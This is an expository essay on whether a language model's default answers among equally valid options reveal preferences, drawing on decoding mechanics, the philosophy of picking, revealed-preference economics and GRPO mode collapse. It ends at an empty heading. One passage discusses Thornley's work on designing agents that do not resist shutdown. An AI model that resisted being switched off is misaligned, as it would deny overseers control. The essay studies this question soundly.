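# Whether a trained model's default choices among equally good options reveal its dispositions

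## The question and the terms it needs

A language model's default choice is the option it selects most often when the request favours none of the options. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, gave a set of small open models the prompt "Give me a random integer between 1 and [N]" and computed the probability of each answer. When N was 30, any of the thirty numbers would have satisfied the request, but Google's gemma-3-4b-it gave 17 a probability of 0.997. A user would have to ask about three hundred times to see a different number. Other models in the study favoured 14, 15 or 23, so nothing about 17 itself forces the choice.

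A regularity like that may be a bare habit or only a trace of the training text, or it may express a preference or a trait that also appears in the model's other behaviour. The question of which it is also arises in cases where the answer matters more. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) mentions software agents that have several functionally equivalent tools, and programming requests that don't specify a language. Defaults are easy-to-collect evidence of what a model does when nobody has told it what to do, but the value of that evidence depends on where the defaults come from.

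### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the model generates text. The network takes the prompt as input and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule then selects one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the rule selects a token that marks the end. The answer a user sees therefore depends on both the network's probabilities and the decoding rule.

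The usual rule is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score $u_i$ by the temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores and so favours the leader, and a high one flattens them. Greedy decoding drops the random draw altogether and always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin work through a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for":

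| Next word | Score | τ = 10 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | always |
| the | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | never |
| your | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | never |
| that | −0.5 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | never |

The odds of "all" against "the" are $e^{0.3/\tau}$, or 1.35 at a temperature of 1 and about 20 at a temperature of 0.1. The scores are the same in every column, but "all" comes out 44% of the time at temperature 1 and every time under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding would still pick "all" every time if it led by only 0.251 to 0.250.

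Greedy answers don't show how strongly a model prefers a number such as 17. Ansari found that the untuned OLMo-2-7B spread its probability almost evenly. Its most likely number, 19, had a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 for every number in a perfectly even spread. If each number is a single token, greedy decoding makes this model answer 19 every time and gemma-3-4b-it answer 17 every time, so a tester who saw only the greedy answers could not tell a slight preference from near-certainty. Huang and Liu also warn against inferring concentration from a repeated greedy answer. Near-ties also make the greedy answer unstable. When Ansari ran identical weights on two machines with different number formats, the greedy results agreed in 117 of 125 conditions. In the other eight, they disagreed completely because a rounding difference had decided which of two almost equal candidates ranked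 first.

When a number takes more than one token, greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Some models write 17 as a 1 followed by a 7, so the probability of the whole answer is the probability of 1, times that of 7 given the 1, times that of stopping there. The stopping term is needed to separate "1" from "17", since both begin with a 1. Greedy decoding picks the most likely first digit before the second is computed. Suppose a model is choosing a number from 1 to 30, and 30 is the most likely answer at 0.10 while the other numbers share the rest evenly. The eleven answers that begin with a 1 then have a combined probability of about 0.34, compared with about 0.13 for the two that begin with a 3, so greedy decoding never prints 30.

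Outsiders cannot read a closed model's probabilities, so a tester has to ask many times and count the answers. The count needs a baseline because some option will always be the most frequent. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, define a model's default as its most frequent valid solution in 32 requests. They point out that if a model chose evenly between two solutions, the more frequent one would still average about 57% of the 32 answers. A default between two solutions is therefore worth explaining only if its share is higher than that.

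### How a model comes by its probabilities

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network processes enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and assigns probabilities to the next token at each position. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Its probabilities after a request for a number estimate how such passages tend to continue. If people write 17 more often than 20 in that position, a good base model should give 17 a higher probability.

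To turn a base model into an assistant, developers continue training it with the same loss on new text, which consists of instructions paired with suitable responses. Jurafsky and Martin reserve the name "instruction tuning" for this stage, but usage varies. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, groups instruction fine-tuning and training on human feedback under "alignment", and experimenters often call any finished assistant "instruction-tuned", whatever mix of methods produced it. Here, "instruction tuning" means all the later training that makes a base model follow requests, whether by examples, rewards or both, because this wide sense is convenient for comparing base models with assistants.

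The part of training that uses rewards is usually reinforcement learning. The model generates replies, each reply is given a score, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring replies more probable. The score may come from human judgements, typically collected by showing people two replies and asking which is better, or from an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests. Unlike an example, which specifies the tokens the model should produce, a reward only scores what the model has already produced, so it doesn't favour either of two different replies with the same score.

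### Equal by which standard?

Whether options are equally good depends on the standard used to compare them, and three standards matter here. Options are equal by the request when each satisfies what the user asked for, equal by the training reward when each would earn the same score, and equal by the model's own ranking when the model ranks none above another.

It is easiest to establish that options are equally good according to the request. Hou and Tang built puzzles in which five entities each take one of five values, with exclusion facts that leave exactly two, four or six solutions, and their prompt stated that any solution was acceptable. In the six-solution puzzles, the default, or most frequent solution, still made up 58–72% of the models' valid answers, compared with about 26% if the models had chosen evenly. The models could also produce the other solutions. When added facts left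 only one particular solution, they gave it 95–100% of the time on average. The request therefore favored no solution and the alternatives were available, but neither fact shows that the solutions were equal under training or to the models themselves.

Two options can easily be equal by one of these standards and unequal by another. A person grading replies to a request for a random number might mark 17 above 20 because it looks more random. The replies are then equal by the request but unequal by the reward. If a user asks for a short program and the grader only runs the tests, a rambling program and a terse one earn the same reward, though the terse one clearly fits the request better. The chooser's own ranking can differ from the request too, since a guest told to "sit anywhere" may still want the window. One can ask the guest, but whether a language model has any ranking to consult is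 part of the dispute, so nobody can assume at the outset that its options are equal or unequal by that standard.

The word "random" in a prompt affects how to read the results. Ansari treats the number task as a matter of calibration, in which a model with no reason to favour any option should spread its probability over all of them. Huang and Liu rightly observe that asking for uniform sampling demands more than asking for a valid number. A thousand replies of 17 would satisfy users who each wanted any number, but they would be a bad random series, even though each reply is valid. When the prompt asks for a random number, a strong default may therefore reflect a failure to randomise rather than a leaning towards 17.

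### What a disposition is

Philosophers use "disposition" for properties like fragility and solubility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, because fragility concerns what the glass would do if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a disposition as having a stimulus condition (being struck) and a manifestation (breaking). The simplest analysis links the two with a conditional: a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case.

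Two well-known kinds of counterexample, masking and mimicking, carry over well to language models. Good packing masks a glass's fragility, because the packed glass would not break if struck. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but an outside factor can mimic fragility if somebody nearby hates the sound of struck styrofoam and would tear the dish apart on hearing it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model returned 42 in 78% of 200 requests for an integer from 1 to 100, but returned 37 in 52% of calls when the prompt added "Do not pick 42". The added words mask the tendency towards 42 without altering the weights that produce it. Greedy decoding mimics a fixed habit, because it always selects the most probable token, even when that token is only slightly more probable than the others.

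The philosophers Manley and Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On their proposal, a thing is disposed to M in C if it would M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds, and what counts as suitable depends partly on context. Dispositions can then come in degrees, and a stable frequency can itself count as a disposition. On this view, gemma-3-4b-it is disposed to answer 17 when it gets that exact prompt at that temperature, even if nothing further underlies the frequency.

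The word "stable" matters there because a fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a ratio found in some collection of things may be a mere tally with no bearing on what would happen next. If a model has open weights, its probability of giving a particular answer to a single prompt can be computed instead of inferred from a tally. This is harder for a broader stimulus such as "requests for a number" in general. Critics of the proportion view object that there is no clear way to count or weight all the possible cases, and such requests can be worded in endlessly many ways. Any percentage is therefore relative to the sample of wordings that an experimenter happened to write.

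Dispositions also differ in breadth. Most philosophers accept that some have many pairs of stimulus and manifestation. A fragile thing, for example, may crack when struck, twisted or shaken. Other dispositions have only one trigger and one response. A thing can have a disposition without wanting anything, as a glass that breaks when struck has no preference for being broken. Showing that a model's default is a disposition therefore doesn't show that the model prefers that option.

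### Four claims

"The default reveals a disposition" can mean any of four things, in roughly rising order of strength, and the evidence that follows has to answer to each of them separately:

1. The default predicts the same choice in the same setting.
2. The default survives changes of wording and order.
3. The default expresses a preference.
4. The default indicates a trait or value that appears elsewhere in the model's behaviour.

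Predicting a model's choices in the same setting requires little more than a stable choice frequency, and gemma-3-4b-it's is more than stable enough. But "the same setting" has to include the exact prompt, the temperature and the decoding rule.

Survival is harder, because even a small change to the prompt can alter the default. In Ansari's data, Qwen3-1.7B favoured 12 with probability 0.81 when it could begin its reply freely, but 15 with probability 0.99 when the reply already began with "Answer:". Sometimes a rule survives when the particular answer does not. When Hou and Tang reversed the order in which their puzzles stated and listed the values, the share of answers giving the solution that an ordered search would now reach first rose by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three main models. The models behave as if they try values in the stated order, which is also a disposition and would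 have predicted the new answers better than a leaning towards one solution.

For the third claim, a preference is a ranking of one option above another that would survive a change of order or wording and a small disadvantage to the higher-ranked option. Huang and Liu use the word for any context-dependent allocation of probability among valid answers. That definition suits their purpose, but it makes every uneven distribution a preference, so the third claim would add nothing to the first. The stricter definition leaves room for picking, which is selecting one option without preferring it to the others. Suppose a model answers 17 by default but switches to 18 as soon as the user mentions that even numbers are slightly handier. The model had picked 17 to break a tie, without preferring it.

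The fourth claim is about traits, which are dispositions that appear across many kinds of situation. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a measured profile describes a model only to the extent that it stays consistent across items, framings and tasks. A trait does not strictly require a preference, since a model could habitually take the first option in a list, in every kind of task, without ranking any option above another.

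Researchers often mean this broadest sense when they speak of a model's dispositions. *EigenBench* (2025), a comparative measure of value alignment, tested five models under five persona instructions (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate). The model accounted for 21% of the variance in scores and the persona for 79%. This is some evidence that models differ in ways that persist across prompts, though a short instruction about character had a much larger effect. *EigenBench* measured values directly, whereas inferring them from a model's tendency to pick 17 would require showing that the two are correlated.

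## Philosophical and economic arguments about choosing without a preference

### Buridan's ass and Leibniz's reply

Philosophers' standard example of choosing without a preference is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. If the donkey only ever moves towards the better bale, it has no reason to move towards either, and it starves. The example is named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, who held that a person who judges two courses equally good can only suspend judgement until something changes. Buridan never wrote about a donkey himself, but later writers used one to make fun of him. Before Buridan, the Persian theologian al-Ghazali had described a man who wants two equally appetising dates and can take only one. Champagne (2015), in *Don’t Be an Ass*, quotes al-Ghazali's conclusion that people must have some quality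 that lets them differentiate between similar things.

Leibniz held that nothing happens without a reason why it happens in that way and not another. A choice between perfectly balanced options would break this principle, so he denied that anyone's options are ever perfectly balanced. He thought people have "small perceptions", too faint to notice, which incline them one way or the other. In a passage of the *Theodicy* that Champagne quotes, he writes that there is always "a prevailing reason which prompts the will to its choice". If the man takes the left-hand date, something inclined him towards it, perhaps a glint on its skin or a trace of memory, even if he is sure he had no preference. On this view, every arbitrary choice expresses something in the chooser, and a man who kept taking the left-hand date would reveal a lasting inclination.

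Champagne accepts that experiments support subliminal influences in some situations, but he sees no reason to assume one in every situation, especially one that nobody could ever detect. He adds that faint influences can balance each other. If the glint pulls the man to the left exactly as hard as a memory pulls him to the right, he is stuck again. This is logically correct, but it hardly weakens Leibniz's position in practice, because many small pulls of varying strength will almost never cancel exactly.

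The more serious problem is that "a prevailing reason" can mean either something that causes a choice or something that makes an option seem better. The glint may draw the man's hand to the left-hand date without making that date seem any better to him. If a friend pointed out the glint afterwards, he could agree that it had moved him and still deny that he had wanted that date more.

### Picking and choosing

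Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains their terms in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine which option they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical. Ullmann-Margalit later gave an example of picking in a yearbook report for 1984–85. A guest is offered a bowl of candies that the guest takes to be identical. The guest may have only one, and would rather have one than none.

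The guest has a good reason to take a candy, and every candy satisfies it equally well, so the guest needs no further reason to take a particular one. The donkey likewise has a good reason to eat, because starving is far worse than eating either pile of hay, and it needs no further reason to choose one pile over the other.

Picking extends beyond trivial cases. Someone who must leave by one of two unmarked doors may know that a great deal depends on which one she takes, yet have no basis for preferring either. A traveller could compare every hotel in a city, but may sensibly book one without doing so to save time. In both cases the options may differ a lot, but the picker either can't compare them or declines to. Picking therefore shows only that no ranking decided between the options, not that they were equally good. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser even suggest, in a line Champagne quotes,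 that people can only pick their basic values, if they select them at all. A person makes choices using the values she already has, and she has no earlier values to use in choosing those.

The definition of picking concerns preferences and doesn't specify what causes a person to take one candy rather than another. The social theorist Jon Elster attributed the selection to perceptual salience or some other feature unrelated to value. Champagne objects that such a cause turns picking into choosing, and he would rather credit people with a self-causing power to "pick". But his objection doesn't follow from the definition. A shopper may take a soup can because it is at eye level without caring which can she gets. Her preferences are still symmetrical, so she has picked, even though her pick had an ordinary cause.

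Stone (2011) argues in *The Concept of Picking* that reasons are causes of action, but that they sometimes fail to single out one option, and the agent then falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Stone distinguishes picking from things that resemble it, such as acting on a hunch or a brute desire. A shopper with a hunch that the left-hand can is fresher believes, however weakly, that it is better, whereas a picker has no such belief. A brute desire for the left-hand one is also a leaning towards it, even if she can't justify it.

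Stone also distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. A person who tosses a coin lets a procedure with odds she knows decide, but picking comes with no guarantee about the odds. A shopper could take the left-hand can every day for a year without preferring it, and she would still be picking. An observer therefore can't infer a preference from lopsided frequencies alone.

### Whether every action shows a preference

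Some economists have denied that last step. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists have largely not followed him. Murray Rothbard, of the Austrian school, went further. "Indifference can never be demonstrated by action," he wrote. He argued that every action shows a definite preference because it takes one thing and forgoes another, and that a person who was indifferent between two alternatives could not choose between them. If he is right, a model's default choice always shows a preference, and there is no need to investigate whether it does.

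*Choice and Indifference* (2010), a reply from within the same school, uses cases in which several actions are tied for best. A mother sees her sons Peter and Paul drowning and has time to rescue only one. She loves them equally, and she would far rather save one than neither. If indifference made choice impossible, she would have to let both drown, but of course she would still jump in. Suppose she rescues Peter. Her preference for saving one son over neither explains why she acted, but nothing in her ranking explains why she saved Peter rather than Paul.

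Even a person who is indifferent between everything he can do has to do something. The article's example is a convict shackled to a wall, who doesn't care whether he rocks from side to side or stays still. Staying still is one of his options, so he cannot abstain. The article concludes that an action reveals less than Rothbard thought. If somebody takes $a$ when $b$ was available, then she did not strictly prefer $b$. That leaves two possibilities:

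$$a \succ b \quad \text{(she prefers } a\text{)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \sim b \quad \text{(she is indifferent)}$$

Her action is equally consistent with both, and an observer needs further evidence to rule one out.

Rothbard's defenders have tried to solve this problem in two ways. Walter Block considers a man with a hundred interchangeable pounds of butter who sells one of them. Block holds that the man valued them all equally until the sale, but ranked the pound he sold below the others the moment he gave it up. *Choice and Indifference* objects that the choice then creates the preference that was supposed to explain it, since that pound was as useful as before.

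Hans-Hermann Hoppe instead redescribes the action. On his account, the indifferent mother chose to rescue a child, not Peter in particular. Champagne objects to the same device in Elster's example of a red umbrella, a blue umbrella and a raincoat, where one might group the umbrellas into a single option. The shopper sees that the umbrellas differ in colour, and if theorists may group options however they like, they could also group all three as things that keep off rain.

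Hoppe's redescription also gives up what an observer would most want from Rothbard's claim, a way to infer a preference from a choice alone. An onlooker who sees the mother rescue Peter can't tell whether she meant to rescue Peter in particular or just a child, and he would need to know this to tell whether she preferred Peter. Both sides therefore end up agreeing that the choice by itself doesn't show whether she did.

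### Letting people say that they are indifferent

Economists often infer indifference from varied choices. If a person takes $a$ on some days and $b$ on others, they conclude that she is indifferent between them, and if she always takes $a$, they conclude that she prefers it. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, finds this inference hard to justify. An indifferent person sees no harm in either choice, so she may always take $a$. She might also randomise in her head, where nobody can observe it.

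Letting people select more than one option gives more information. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, did this with 138 subjects and six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick as many pairs as they liked. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random, and the subject took home a pair from it. Subjects who had ticked only some of the pairs on that menu then chose which one to take. They kept £2.40 in cash if they chose a pair they had ticked, but only £1.20 if they switched to another. Subjects who had ticked every pair received one at random and kept the full £2.40. This is harmless for someone who is indifferent, but anyone who likes one pair less risks getting it.

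On menus of two, subjects ticked both pairs 16% of the time. An ordinary experiment would have recorded a winner each time. Gerasimou then looked for the ranking, with ties allowed, that best fitted each subject's answers. For 100 of the 138 subjects, a ranking fitted once he discarded at most 15 of the 50 answers, and 83 of those 100 best-fitting rankings contained at least one tie. The average was more than three ties among the fifteen possible comparisons. That allowance for discarded answers is generous, but fitting a ranking to simulated subjects who answered at random always required discarding at least 25.

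The number of these ties that reflect true indifference is less certain. An indifferent subject loses nothing by ticking a single box, so the method can miss ties. It can also record false ones, because a subject who can't decide may tick both boxes. Subjects who ticked more options tended to be less consistent, which fits the possibility of false ties.

Mistaking a pick for a preference can do harm. In Gerasimou's example, Anna wants her community to plant trees, and two neighbours would be equally happy with trees or a playground. Asked to name one, both neighbours happen to say playground. The playground wins by two votes to one, although planting trees would have pleased Anna and left neither neighbour worse off.

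People can be indifferent between options that differ slightly. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined a long row of coffee cups, each with one gram more sugar than the cup before. A drinker would be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) looked for this range of indifference in an experiment with lines on a screen. Their 113 subjects selected one of two lines and could earn about 33 cents more for each extra pixel of length. The experimenters told them that one line was always longer. In some blocks of trials, subjects could also leave the selection to a computerised coin flip, which Duffy and Smith count as expressing indifference.

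When the lines differed by one pixel out of 240 and subjects had to select one, they selected the longer 49.7% of the time, so they evidently couldn't tell the lines apart. Yet when they could use a coin flip instead, they did so in only 19% of trials, and only one subject used it on all five showings of that pair. Across all the pairs, there were 518 cases in which a subject used the coin at least once in five showings, but the subject used it every time in only three of those cases. Use of the coin fell gradually as the difference grew, to 6% at twenty pixels, where a flip cost an average of $3.33 if that trial counted for payment.

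One option was always better, so the subjects' coin flips mostly show that they couldn't see the difference, and perhaps that they liked flipping coins. They are not pure cases of indifference. But the experiment suggests that people seldom report consistently that they can't tell two options apart, even when their selections are no better than chance. An observer who saw only one selection per person would have found a "preferred" line every time.

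### The small-improvement test

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a better test, which is to add a small bonus to the option the person did not take. If she was indifferent, any bonus should make her switch, but if she had a real preference, a small enough bonus won't. Philosophers call this kind of check a small-improvement test.

Danan turned the suggestion into a theorem by separating two rankings. The behavioural ranking, $\succsim_B$, records what a person would select, and the cognitive ranking, $\succsim_C$, records what she likes at least as much as what. The only link he assumes between them is that she never selects something she likes strictly less. Take a person who selects between bundles of two goods by looking first at the total quantity and then, if the totals are equal, at the quantity of good 1. Offered $(2,1)$ or $(1,2)$, she always takes $(2,1)$. Three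 explanations fit everything she does:

- She likes things exactly as she selects them, and so prefers $(2,1)$.
- She likes only the total, and uses good 1 to break ties.
- She doesn't care about any of it, and her whole pattern of selection is a habit.

Now raise the rejected bundle slightly, to $(1, 2.001)$. Its total is higher, so she takes it, and she would do so for any increase at all. Danan's rule for recovering what she likes captures this:

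$$a \succsim_C a' \iff a \in \mathrm{cl}\{\,b : b \succsim_B a'\,\}$$

The symbol cl stands for closure, which adds to a set every point that the set comes arbitrarily close to. She likes $a$ at least as much as $a'$ exactly when there are options arbitrarily close to $a$ that she would select over $a'$. Some bundles arbitrarily close to $(1,2)$ are ones she would select over $(2,1)$, so she likes $(1,2)$ at least as much as $(2,1)$, and she was only breaking a tie when she consistently selected $(2,1)$.

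The rule depends on two assumptions about preferences. Continuity means that a strict preference survives a sufficiently small improvement to the lesser option, which rules out the first explanation. Nonsatiation means that a slightly better option always exists nearby, which rules out the third. Neither assumption is based on her observed choices. A person who cared about good 1 but would not give up any of the total for it would choose the same way, and the rule would wrongly classify her as indifferent.

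Leibniz could fall back on this position, since his small perceptions might amount to a liking too slight to outweigh anything. The test can't refute him, but it can show that the liking is worth less than a penny to the person who has it. Such a liking would predict only how that person breaks ties.

In practice the bonus also has to be large enough to notice. Luce's coffee drinker would not switch cups for one more gram of sugar, even if she loved sugar, because she couldn't taste it. But a large bonus can outweigh a mild but real preference. A bonus of money is easier to notice, since anyone can see that £5 is more than nothing, but the experimenter still learns only whether a preference is worth more or less than the sum offered.

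### When options resist comparison

So far every chooser has been able to compare her options. Champagne mentions the philosopher Mark Balaguer's distinction between choosing from two cans of the same soup and choosing between a can of soup and a banana, but sets it aside because both cases involve options of equal utility. That assumes soup and bananas can be measured on a single scale. Options are incomparable when the chooser ranks neither above the other and does not rank them as equal either. Suppose a woman can't decide between a week at the seaside and a week in the mountains. If the two were exactly equal to her, £5 off the price of one should decide it, but many people would still be undecided after the discount.

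The table shows how the test works for five people. The first values the seaside at £200 more than the mountains. For those who can't compare the holidays, it assumes that £1,000 is enough to make the mountains clearly better.

| Chooser | Seaside or mountains | Seaside or mountains + £5 | Seaside + £5 or mountains | Seaside or mountains + £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the seaside by £200 | seaside | seaside | seaside | mountains |
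| Indifferent, no habit | varies | mountains | seaside | mountains |
| Indifferent, takes the seaside by habit | seaside | mountains | seaside | mountains |
| Can't compare, no habit | varies | varies | varies | mountains |
| Can't compare, takes the seaside by habit | seaside | seaside | seaside | mountains |

The second column of offers identifies the indifferent people, because £5 is enough to make them choose the mountains every time. The person who can't compare the holidays and has no habit can also be identified, because her choices still vary after either holiday has improved. But the top and bottom rows are identical, because a person who prefers the seaside and a person who can't compare the holidays but always books the seaside respond the same way to every offer in the table. Changing the order or wording of the offer may expose the habit if it was a habit of taking whatever came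 first, but it wouldn't expose a habit of choosing the seaside itself.

*Randomization vs. selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that randomising between incomparable options can lose money. Suppose the woman who can't compare the two holidays has a seaside booking plus £5. Somebody offers her the mountains in exchange, and she tosses a coin. If she accepts, he offers her the seaside without the £5, and she tosses again. A quarter of the time she ends up with her original booking but £5 poorer, and he can repeat the offers. Deliberately sticking to one option avoids the loss. Someone indifferent between the holidays would turn down the first swap, because she prefers the seaside plus £5 to the mountains. So a chooser with no ranking can have good reason to adopt a fixed default, and the steadiness of that default then reflects the reason rather than a liking for the option.

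An observer who sees more than one selection per menu can learn more than the table shows. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows that, under a weakened version of the usual consistency axiom, choice behaviour can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. Suppose a person with no preference between the seaside and the mountains is offered the seaside, the mountains, and the seaside plus £5. If she is indifferent, the seaside plus £5 is now her single best option. If she can't compare the two places, she will rule out the plain seaside but still find the mountains acceptable. The observer therefore has to learn every option she would accept, either by repeating the offer or by letting her tick several boxes, as Gerasimou did. Repeating the offer won't help if she has settled into choosing the same option out of habit.

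### Defining preference by reliable choice

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes variable choice part of the definition of lacking a preference. He wants to design artificial agents that don't resist being switched off, and his plan requires them to have no preference between being switched off sooner and later. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because a slight improvement to either prospect would turn it into a preference, so he needs a lack of preference that persists despite small improvements.

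According to *The Shutdown Problem*, an agent lacks a preference between two lotteries (options whose outcomes may be uncertain) if and only if it would not reliably choose either one. The agent is indifferent if every improvement ("sweetening") or worsening ("souring") of either lottery would give it a preference. If it would still lack a preference after some sweetening or souring, it has a preferential gap, which is Thornley's name for incomparability. The two rows marked "no habit" in the table fit these definitions exactly.

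In the habitual rows, however, Thornley's definition counts the default as a preference. An indifferent person who always books the seaside chooses it reliably, so by this definition she prefers it, even though she would switch for a penny. Likewise, gemma-3-4b-it prefers 17 to 18 because it picks 17 with near certainty. The definition is reasonable for Thornley's purpose, since people who have to live with an agent care about what it will do. It is less useful for finding out what a default reveals, because it makes any sufficiently steady default a preference. The stricter definition, which also requires the choice to persist when the chosen option is made slightly worse, lets experiments on people and models test whether a default reflects a preference.

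### Causes that are not rankings

*Choice and Indifference* leaves it to psychology, neuroscience or some other field to explain why the mother went to Peter. Perhaps she saw him first. That cause lies partly in her, since another parent on the same bank might have looked in the other direction. It might even let us predict that she would reach for Peter again in the same situation. She would then have a disposition to rescue Peter in that situation without ranking either son above the other. Champagne's self-causing will, if people have one, would not supply a ranking either. Leibniz can keep his claim that something in the chooser always settles the choice, but he needs a further argument to call that something a preference.

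The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can rest on many different causal mechanisms. If so, finding the mechanism behind a selection isn't enough to tell a preference from a habit. The difference lies in how the selection would change if the chooser's beliefs or the options on offer changed. For example, two shoppers both take the can at the front of the shelf, one because she thinks the front cans are fresher and the other because it is nearest. If both learn that the shop puts its oldest stock at the front, the first will reach to the back. The second, if she doesn't care about freshness, will still take the front can.

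## How training produces a default when the reward is indifferent

A trained model gives right answers and avoids wrong ones because of the rewards it received. When several right answers would have earned the same reward, though, the reward doesn't directly explain why the model keeps giving the same one, so that default must come from something else in the training process.

### Why equal reward leaves the division open

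In the simplest case, an automatic checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$, the expected reward, which training aims to raise, is the total probability of the right answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)$$

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that once wrong answers have zero probability, every way of dividing the probability among the right answers is optimal (Theorem 4.1). This is because the right answers' probabilities then add up to 1, the maximum. If a puzzle has two solutions, A and B, a model that always gives A earns the same maximum reward as one that gives each solution half the time.

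How a model divides its probability between two equally good answers, A and B, doesn't affect its reward, even while it still makes errors. A model that gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.4 and a wrong answer with 0.1 earns 0.9 on average. It would earn the same if it gave A with probability 0.9 and never gave B. A model can therefore get a perfect score with any default or none, and its final split between A and B depends on the course training takes.

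### How a small lead grows

Lochab and colleagues analyse Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $K$ answers and scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All the right answers in a group have the same positive advantage, $A^+$, and all the wrong ones have the same negative advantage. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

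This rule treats A and B alike, but it tends to widen any gap between them. Lochab and colleagues break the process into four steps, beginning with uneven sampling. An answer with probability $\pi(y)$ appears an average of $K\pi(y)$ times in a group of $K$, so in a group of eight, A appears 4 times on average and B 3.2 times. Chance can also make the counts uneven when the probabilities are equal. If A and B each had probability 0.5, a group of eight would split four to four only 27% of the time.

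Among right answers, the more frequent one gets a larger update, because GRPO adds a term for every copy of an answer in the group and each copy of a right answer has the same advantage. If every answer has its own logit, a right answer's logit rises by the learning rate times the advantage times the number of copies.

The ratio between the two answers then widens. Subtracting the expected change for B from the expected change for A gives the average drift:

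$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\right]=\eta\,A^+K\,\bigl(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\bigr)$$

Take the probabilities above, with eight samples and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01. The average reward is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so a right answer has an advantage of $(1-0.9)/0.3$, or about 0.33. The drift is $0.01\times0.33\times8\times0.1$, or about 0.0027 nats a step (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm). A's lead begins at $\log(0.5/0.4)$, or 0.223 nats. If the drift stayed constant, the lead would take about 84 steps to double, which would turn a ratio of 5 to 4 into 25 to 16. But the drift grows as the gap between the probabilities widens.

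Finally, an answer can become too rare to sample. The chance that it appears at least once in a group is $1-(1-\pi(y))^K$, which is under 8% for a probability of 0.01 and a group size of eight. In groups where it doesn't appear, it gets no push, and it loses probability as the logits of other right answers rise. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, which is slightly too strong. Although a rare answer is seldom sampled, it can recover when it is, because in a group containing an error it gets the same push as any other right answer that appears once.

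Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare the process to natural selection. They study an idealised version of GRPO without sampling noise and find that a right answer gains share among the right answers only if its share exceeds the sum of all their squared shares. With three right answers at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the sum is 0.345, so the answer at 0.35 grows at first. But as the largest share grows, the sum rises above the second answer's share, and the answer that started with the largest share eventually has all of it.

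In this model, GRPO has the opposite effect on wrong answers. It pushes down hardest on the wrong answers that the policy samples most, so their shares even out as their total probability shrinks. Training of this kind therefore makes a model's correct answers repetitive and its mistakes more varied.

### Whether the reward itself is to blame

Sampling luck isn't needed for the gap to widen. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse exact gradient ascent on the expected reward, with no sampling at all. For any two answers $i$ and $j$, they derive

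$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an answer's probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average reward. For two right answers, $a$ is simply the probability of an error, so the ratio widens in proportion to the error probability times the gap. Raising the logit of a likely answer adds more expected reward than raising the logit of an unlikely one by the same amount. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on whichever right answer is already ahead.

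The collapse depends on taking ordinary gradient steps on logits as well as on the indifferent reward. Rad and colleagues describe a different update that also increases the expected reward, but doesn't cause the collapse. It multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A}$ and then rescales the total to 1. Two right answers have the same advantage $A$, so both get the same factor and their ratio never changes. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the collapse is a property of the expected-reward objective, whatever algorithm optimises it.

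### Who wins

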